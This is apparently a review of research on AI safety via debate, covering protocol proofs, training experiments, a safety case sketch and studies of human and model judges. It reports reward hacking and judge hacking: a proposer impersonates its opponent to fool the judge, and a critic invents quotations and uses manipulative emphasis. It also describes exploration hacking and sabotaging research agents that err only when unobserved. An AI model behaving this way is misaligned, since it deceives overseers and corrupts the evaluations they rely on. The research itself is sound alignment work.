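5. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by that amount.
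6. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

For example, suppose Bob gives the claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains on average 0.3 times the stake for that round.

In the payments debate, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the error is. When the dispute reaches the group of 1,024 entries, he says that Alice's figure for each half has a 50% chance of being right. She doesn't know which half is wrong either, so she can't predict whether his estimates are too high or too low, and on average she gains nothing. Under the earlier rule, Bob lost if neither debater could find the flaw, but now Alice has to show where his estimate is wrong.

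The new rule gives a dishonest Bob an exploit of his own. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that requires ten sub-claims to be true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each sub-claim a 90% probability of being true, which is only ten percentage points too low, but it implies that the whole claim is certainly false. Alice can question him on only one sub-claim, where his error looks small.

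The protocol therefore guarantees a win for true claims only if the breakdown is stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In Bob's example, a 10% chance of error on each sub-claim is enough to reverse the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is at least 10. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice gains more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost earlier.

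If the breakdown is stable and Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of breaking claims down, whatever Bob does. If she answers some of the original questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that reduces her average payoff roughly in proportion to the share she gets wrong. This strategy takes more computing power than hers, but not vastly more. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob responds to her strategy, Alice is therefore right on nearly every question.

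This guarantee has three limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win a particular debate with a false answer. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the designers still have to find him through training. The computing power in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

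The stability requirement makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. If Alice can support a true claim only with an unstable breakdown, Bob can defeat it, and the designers don't get a correct answer. An honest Bob can still win on average against a false claim, even when the breakdown is unstable and neither debater can find the flaw.

The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which affected the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. The earlier definition limited changes in the probability of each sub-claim given the others, while the corrected one limits changes in each sub-claim's overall probability.

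### Making fragile breakdowns lose

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a protocol in which Bob tests how easily a few errors could reverse Alice's conclusion, instead of estimating probabilities. If her breakdown is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with the ones that matter most more likely to be picked.

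Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most of these sub-claims are true". They also agree on a limit, ρ, for how sensitive a breakdown may be. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If her answers don't lead to her answer for the current claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
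3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the breakdown. If it is greater than ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate moves to this sub-claim and returns to step 2.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's judgment.

### How Bob calculates the sensitivity

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which researchers originally developed to study how many queries a program must make to solve a problem. It is based on sensitive blocks. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which changing all the answers at once would reverse the conclusion.

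Suppose the rule is that Alaska is a good choice if the traveller's passport will arrive in time and at least two of three guidebooks recommend it. Alice says the passport will arrive and all three guidebooks recommend Alaska. The passport is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of guidebooks. A single guidebook isn't, because the other two would still be enough.

Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. The weights of all the blocks that contain a given sub-claim may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight he can reach:

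maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain sub-claim i, for every i.

In the example, he gives the passport a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of guidebooks a weight of ½. Each guidebook belongs to two pairs, so it reaches the limit of 1. The total is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5.

A problem of this kind, in which both the goal and the limits are sums, is a linear program. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, that gives the same number. Here the dual puts a weight tᵢ of at least 0 on each sub-claim instead of each block:

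minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in block B, for every sensitive block B.

Bob can give the passport a weight of 1 and each guidebook ½. Any two guidebooks then add up to 1, as required, and the total is again 2.5.

Bob uses the dual weights to choose which sub-claim to check. He divides each weight by the total, so he picks the passport with probability 1/2.5, or 40%, and each guidebook with probability 20%. He catches Alice 40% of the time whether she lied about the passport or about two guidebooks. If he had chosen among the four sub-claims with equal probability, he would have caught a lie about the passport only 25% of the time.

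### Why Bob catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ

The proof traces a false claim down through the rounds. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her breakdown passes both tests. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly.

1. B contains at least one sub-claim. If all her sub-answers were right, the agreed rule would give the right answer to the current claim, but it gives her wrong one.
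2. B is a sensitive block. Reversing the answers in B would make all the sub-answers right, so the rule would then give the right answer instead of hers.
3. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, because this is true of every sensitive block.
4. All the dual weights together add up to at most ρ. Otherwise Alice would have lost the sensitivity test.
5. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. He therefore picks one from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

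When he picks from B, the debate moves to another false answer and the same reasoning applies. This has a chance of at least 1/ρ in each round, so the chance that it happens in all d rounds is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. The judge then finds that Alice's last answer is false, and she loses. If she fails a test along the way, she loses sooner, so her overall chance of losing is still at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

Bob never needs to know which of Alice's answers are wrong, and ordinary software could do his part of the calculation. His chances are the same whether or not Alice knows where the flaw is, so obfuscating the argument doesn't help her.

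Repetition doesn't help her either, although it raised her score under some of the graded semantics. If she states one false point in 20 different wordings, all 20 sub-claims are false, and Bob is more likely to pick one of them.

Alice wins whatever Bob does if she is honest, uses a low-sensitivity breakdown and can answer all the sub-claims. If she lies, an honest Bob has at least the stated chance of catching her, whatever her strategy. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and that the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. They expect this to make training more stable, but report no experiments.

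### Two-thirds of the papers or 50 out of 99

Li and colleagues describe an AI system that writes a social science paper and has to justify a statistical assumption. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption.

If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers can meet the condition. Alice must then be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. The exact sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

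Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If she is wrong about even one, she no longer has a majority. Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is 50.

| Papers that Alice counts in support | False ones needed to reverse the result | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | About 3.9 | About 26% |
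| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The difference grows with every round. Suppose a debate about whether a paper is correct has three rounds, and each round breaks a claim into 99 sub-claims. The first 99 might be about the paper's data and methods. The full argument then ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims, but with ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie in at least one in every 4³ = 64 debates.

A 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie is too low for an important decision, so the designers can run the debate many times and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. The chance that a lie survives n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 293. People would have to make 293 judgments instead of 970,299.

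This calculation assumes that the human judge is always right about the last sub-claim and that an honest Alice never makes a mistake. If errors by either of them made her lose 1% of the runs, a true claim would survive all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The designers could allow her a few losses, but they would then need many more than 293 runs to distinguish an honest debater who loses 1% of runs from a liar who may lose only 1.6%.

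Alice could also try to exploit the agreed rule by leaving out papers that disagree with her. A majority of papers settles the question only if the list is complete, but every sub-claim on an incomplete list may still be true, and Bob will then find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people can easily verify whether the agreed rule gives the right answer for a breakdown. The rule may reject breakdowns that are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes one loses. How well the protocol works in practice would depend on how reliably people can make this check.

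### True claims that lose

Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so Alice's claim is true. If the limit is 4, she loses anyway, because her breakdown has a sensitivity of 50. She can win only by supporting the claim in a way that depends less on any one paper.

Mathematical proofs have the same difficulty. If a proof has 50 steps and every step is necessary, a breakdown into those steps also has a sensitivity of 50. A true theorem can't win under a limit of 4 if no less sensitive argument supports it. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half gives each split a sensitivity of only 2, but a long proof needs many splits, and each one halves Bob's minimum chance of finding the error.

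The count of payments fails for this reason. It takes 20 splits to reach a single payment, so the formula guarantees Bob a chance of only 1 in 1,048,576. His chance was higher in the example because 1,024 payments were false, but the guarantee has to cover a count that is wrong by one. Alice could still win with a less exact claim, such as that the company made at least half the payments on the list. If that claim is false and she says every payment is genuine, more than half of her answers are wrong, so Bob has a better than even chance of finding a false payment in one random check.

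Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions that depend on imprecise human judgments. A conclusion that would change if a person misjudged one of 50 papers deserves suspicion even if it is true. This reasoning is less convincing for mathematics, where a good proof may depend on every step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could have debaters give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

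### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't need far fewer judgments

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without learning more about how people make their judgments. Suppose Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's entire breakdown, and can choose each question after hearing the answer to the last. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, they need at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ human judgments. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and 99% reliability, they need at least 63.

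The proof relies on the fact that they can't check all the final claims often. There must therefore be a set of claims that they rarely check, but whose answers would reverse the conclusion if changed. If they ask for m judgments, there is always such a set that they check with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Changing the answers in this set makes their conclusion wrong, and they usually won't notice. The proof assumes that all the final claims are different questions and that each breakdown in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

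The bound applies to each argument separately, which is stronger than showing that some difficult arguments exist. If the least sensitive breakdown of a claim has a sensitivity of 50, no other protocol can judge that claim efficiently.

The result depends on treating human judgment as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask a person a question and get an answer, but can't use any knowledge of how the person reached it. Interactive proofs for computer programs avoid this limit because the checker knows the program's instructions and can exploit their mathematical structure. Li and colleagues think doing the same with people is implausible, because it would essentially require someone to "read the code" of human judgment. They leave open whether weaker knowledge of how people judge would help.

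As Li and colleagues describe it, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses such structure to work with a single prover and no opponent. One of its methods requires the source of answers to follow a simple algebraic pattern, so the lower bound doesn't apply. Another requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity.

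### A test of the prover-estimator game

These guarantees describe what debaters could achieve with good strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models would learn such strategies through reinforcement learning in prover-estimator debate. They call their experiment the first complete test of the protocol with trained models.

The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked the final sub-claims several times and decided by majority vote.

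Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question. The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration but the prover only in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the theory requires. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). They rewarded the prover for finding sub-claims where the estimator's probabilities were wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

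Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score continued to vary widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far training had moved the prover from the original model stayed almost flat, so an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same.

Guan and Hou also tried models with about three billion and eight billion parameters. The estimator's Brier score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

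In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's first sub-claim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

These failures made each other worse. When sub-claims were unrelated, the judge models gave unreliable verdicts, and the estimator couldn't learn good probabilities from those verdicts. The prover then had no consistent mistakes to exploit, so its reward gave it little information about how to improve. The theory assumes that each debater can find a nearly optimal response to the other, but these models hardly responded to each other.

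Guan and Hou's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the mismatch between the incentives and what the models could learn is structural rather than a matter of scale. As they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded sensible breakdowns. They also trained the estimator on the judge models' answers to individual sub-claims, whereas the original protocol rewards consistency between rounds and uses outside judgment only in the last round.

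The test also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou didn't deliberately include any and the prover never became skilled enough to invent them. It does show that the right incentives aren't enough if the models can't perform the basic tasks. The researchers recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both debaters together.

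Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob wouldn't have to learn to estimate probabilities, which would avoid one of the problems in this experiment. Alice would still have to learn to break claims down sensibly, which the provers in the experiment couldn't do.

### What a safety argument based on debate still has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case would need if developers trained the system through debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the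 data centre.

The argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers in nearly all cases.
- The agent won't become much less accurate during use.
- The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think developers can yet make a strong case for safety along these lines. The main gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use an objection that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether Alice's reward falls, but no reliable method exists. Guan and Hou's results point to a simpler obstacle, since their models failed to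 learn the game but showed no sign of holding back.

The second claim needs a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires stability, but it includes no evidence that stability holds. The 2026 protocol strengthens this part of the case with a guarantee for each question, but it still requires stability. Developers would have to show that enough of the agent's research questions have stable breakdowns. If too few do, the debates will reject many correct answers.

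Even a stable argument may not capture what a researcher knows. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which people acquire by working on many problems and can't easily defend step by step. Prover-estimator debate also has no cross-examination to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a word between sub-claims.

The second claim also requires good human judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but they expect debaters to learn to exploit systematic ones. Since people can't judge every training debate, the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges. Developers would need evidence both that people judge the final claims well and that the model reproduces their judgments accurately. A capable judge model might misrepresent those judgments on purpose to help the system being trained.

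For the third claim, the developers would keep training the agent through debate while it is in use, so that it faces the same incentives as before. They would also hold repeated debates about each finished research paper and use the paper only if it passed every one.

The fourth claim limits the approach to settings where a few bad answers can do only a little damage. Even there, a low error rate may not be enough, because the errors needn't be random. An agent that wanted to cause harm could answer honestly almost all the time and give false answers only when human judges are least likely to notice and several errors together would do the most damage.

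## Speaking order, the last word and debaters trained to please the judge

Buhl and colleagues expected debaters to learn to exploit any systematic mistake their judge makes. This is called judge hacking, which is learned behaviour that raises the reward from the judge without making the answer more correct. It can also happen without a debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 language models on school mathematics problems, using a model's verdicts as the reward and no reference answers. Over three runs, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

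An opponent should make this harder, because it gains by showing the judge what is wrong with a convincing answer. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether it does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the models made judges more accurate when they heard a debate, but not when they heard a single adviser. But the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, so the study couldn't show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

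### A proposer trained with and without a critic

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker judge decides whether her final answer is right. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters. It reasons privately before each turn, and the judge sees only what it writes afterwards. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout training.

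The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. Alice started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was assessing a debater that was better than it was at solving these problems.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Bob's critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses points for going over. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded Alice for answering correctly.

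| What determined Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the first row and the last, or about 45%. This is a small gain. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they admit this is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also rests on only three runs without Bob and four with him.

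The shape of the accuracy curves matters more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when Alice had passed her peak, so developers who trained her alone could easily stop too late. Her accuracy rose more slowly with Bob partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train her solutions.

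Unlike the small models that Guan and Hou trained, both debaters learned to play their game. The researchers checked this by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both improved at first and then seemed to plateau. There was no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018.

### How Alice hacked the judge when nobody answered her

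In one test problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile during the day, one at a time and in order. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

Late in training without Bob, Alice answered 128. Any of the first seven letters may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, and Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, and the total is 704.

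Alice filled the rest of her solution with imagined comments from the other players, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob did not take part in this version, but Alice's instructions had mentioned an opponent. The judge repeated her steps, called the reasoning sound and ruled for her.

This impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's written instructions were to ignore persuasive language and to check whether the final answer was correct, but they didn't stop the trick.

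Flattery is also a structural exploit, since the same comments fit any problem. An experiment supports this: training on only a fifth of the problems greatly widened the gap between Alice's results on practised and new problems when the reward came from the correct answers, but widened it only a little when the reward came from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where hacking works could therefore teach a habit that spreads to all of them.

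Two simpler fixes that didn't use an opponent failed. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, but she hacked this judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered her best accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

### What the critic learned

With Bob in the game, Alice stopped impersonating the other players, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some of Bob's critiques were the kind the method depends on. In one debate, Alice was looking for the smallest value of an expression and chose a point that was valid only if a cubic equation had three positive solutions. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real solution there, and the judge rejected her answer.

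Other critiques were quibbles, such as complaints that the problem didn't say whether the numbers were real or complex. The researchers' summary, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes Bob using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Bob often conceded that Alice was right early in training, but rarely did by the end.

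His instructions made little difference to these habits, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He developed them both when he was told that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm a correct solution, and when he was asked for the strongest evidence against her.

The same thing happened when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. At first Alice complied, but sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After more training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, which was an easier way to win. As the researchers acknowledge, this is an easy test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model, because an instruction is easier to override than a learned goal.

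The limit on Bob's critiques was essential. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. They give no figures for these runs, but they conclude that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the protocol restricts the players.

### When a dishonest critic still trains an honest proposer

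DeepMind discards Bob after training and keeps only Alice's first answer. The researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can regardless of the truth. They accept that he may lie, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers.

Whether this works depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of Alice's right answers and 40% of her wrong ones, and Bob's capital letters lower both figures by 30 percentage points. The judge is now too harsh, but still accepts Alice's right answers 40 percentage points more often than her wrong ones. If Bob's critiques become so effective that the judge rejects everything, Alice loses whether she is right or wrong and has no reason to improve.

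*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* mentions a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen model on easier problems. The proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious complaints. The judge, a much smaller Llama model, increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first critique, wait for the proposer's reply, and then condemn the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

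A Bob like this would object to everything, so he would be little use in the 2023 design of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where users trust an answer unless the second debater raises a flaw.

A further experiment suggests that Bob's dishonesty doesn't come from ignorance. The researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its verdict. In ordinary debate training, then, Bob may know that a solution is wrong and still find it easier to persuade the judge with a quibble than with the real mistake.

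The judging rule adds to this difficulty because the judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may itself have to solve the problem.

### Whether a reply to the critic helps

If debaters attack each other's arguments in turn and nobody checks the attacks, the last speaker wins. DeepMind's judge does check them, but Bob still speaks last and can tailor his critique to Alice's finished solution. The obvious remedy is to let Alice reply.

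The researchers found no advantage in this with the usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Bob could then sway it easily, and he began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and accuse her of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the usual judge. Like Bob, she used capital letters in her replies.

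Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same issue without training any debaters. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which came to about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500. At the end of each exchange, a weaker model judge gave a probability that the proposer, Alice, was right. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate how accurate Alice would be if she always submitted the solution with the best prospects out of ten or twenty, and Bob always chose the most damaging of ten critiques.

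The experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, a proposer who simply chose what the judge liked best won more often but was right less often. Adding a critique removed this effect. Letting Alice, the proposer, reply to the critique raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Her win rate rose more sharply on the proofs, where having the last word helped her defend wrong ones.

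Arcadia Alignment also found that it hardly mattered whether Bob chose his critique carefully or at random from the 50, though it notes that its sample was too small to detect modest effects. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that didn't train along with Alice worked no better than having no critic, which suggests that the quality of the critique does matter. The methods probably explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of ten solutions to each question, which can't teach Alice a trick that works on every question. DeepMind trained Alice, and months of training against a critic that never changes could teach her what that critic overlooks.

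Rebuttals matter less when nobody has trained the debaters to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and both debaters then argued for two rounds. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

That benefit appeared in three of the five pairs of models tested on code and logic. In those pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than after hearing the proposer alone, and didn't reject noticeably more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. Those judges also checked far less of the solution once a critic had spoken, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. An untrained critic can therefore cause a weak judge to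 check less, even when the critic isn't trying to mislead.

### Evidence for a first speaker's and a second speaker's advantage

Experiments on speaking order seem to contradict each other. Carro and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges can favour the debater who speaks second, so they avoided alternating speeches in their later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. DeepMind's experience with Bob also suggests that reading the other side's argument first gives a debater an advantage.

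*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found the reverse with human judges. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, in which one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. When the model accusing the culprit spoke first, 63% of participants chose correctly. When it spoke second, only 41% did, and the other 59% sided with the opening speaker.

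The first speaker therefore won a majority either way. But the experiment used only four stories, and the order never changed within a story. The accuser of the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Perhaps the culprit was easier to recognise in the first pair, while the innocent suspect looked guiltier in the second. The researchers had picked innocent suspects whom many earlier readers had wrongly believed guilty. Showing each story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

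Even if the effect is real, it needn't conflict with the others, because order works in two ways. The first speaker can shape how a reader sees the case, while the second can tailor arguments to what the opponent has said. Liu and colleagues weakened the second speaker's advantage by having debaters open with selected facts, without accusing anybody, and by barring new evidence from the rebuttals. DeepMind let Bob attack any part of a finished solution and rewarded the attacks that worked. The later speaker's advantage should grow with training, because debaters can get better at adapting to an opponent.

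### Rhetoric that moves human judges

Liu and colleagues mainly studied style. They rewrote one side's arguments in each debate to exploit one of four weaknesses: relying too much on the first piece of information, mistaking length for quality, trusting technical language, and overlooking logical fallacies. The rewritten side was the true one in some debates and the false one in others. On average, the rewriting moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

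The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which trick works best. It may also overstate how well the tricks work in general, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models that judged it first. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, and such training would also select for the most effective tricks.

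Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a biased style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Some may have noticed the style only because they already disbelieved the speaker, so this doesn't prove that warning judges would help. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. Some courts have tried such checklists, but nobody has tested them in AI debate.

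### People and models as judges of the same debates

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues gives a more hopeful picture of human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, with three short speeches on each side. The judges stated their opinion before and after reading. The human experiments involved 507 people, and about half of those in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

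The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were all statistically significant. People who questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate didn't improve.

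These results are weaker evidence for human judges than the study's title suggests. People began below 50%, so a debate that just confused them into guessing would have raised their score by almost nine points. In a further test, people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. Their score of 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance, and 57.6% is no better. The models mostly began with little room to improve. The researchers then gave them true or false beliefs about the topic in advance, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Under those conditions, debate raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%.

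The results still depend on the kind of judge. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate after a debate if its initial belief was true and less accurate if it was false, as though it had looked for confirmation in each debate. Irving and colleagues worried about this belief bias in people. Gemma's decline fits Elasky and colleagues' findings about judges too weak to check a critic.

Using several judges helped people more than models. When *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case added nothing. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer switched to the correct one just 17.7% of the time.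 Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, although in panels of three the difference could have been due to chance.

The human studies measure how well people judge debaters that weren't trained to exploit them. DeepMind's study measures how trained debaters behave toward a judge that can't learn. No published experiment has had people judge debaters that spent thousands of rounds learning what fools people.

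### What each remedy costs

*Simultaneous speeches* prevent each side from adapting to what the other says in the same round. Barnes and colleagues used them, as did both Carro's team and Elasky's in 2026. But every answer then comes a round late, so Alice can't reply to an objection Bob raises in the final round, though she can also use that round to make a claim that Bob can't answer. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the opening speeches can't be simultaneous, because Bob, the critic, has to read a solution before he can criticise it.

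*A ban on new arguments in rebuttal* would forbid the critic's sudden condemnation in the final turn. But if an honest Bob first noticed a real mistake while reading Alice's reply, he couldn't point it out. The judge must also decide what counts as new. When Alice answers a false total by splitting it into two halves, she introduces two numbers that nobody has mentioned. A strict judge would reject them, and debaters could no longer use this method to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. The ban therefore suits debates over a fixed body of evidence, like the detective stories, better than debates that break a claim into smaller ones.

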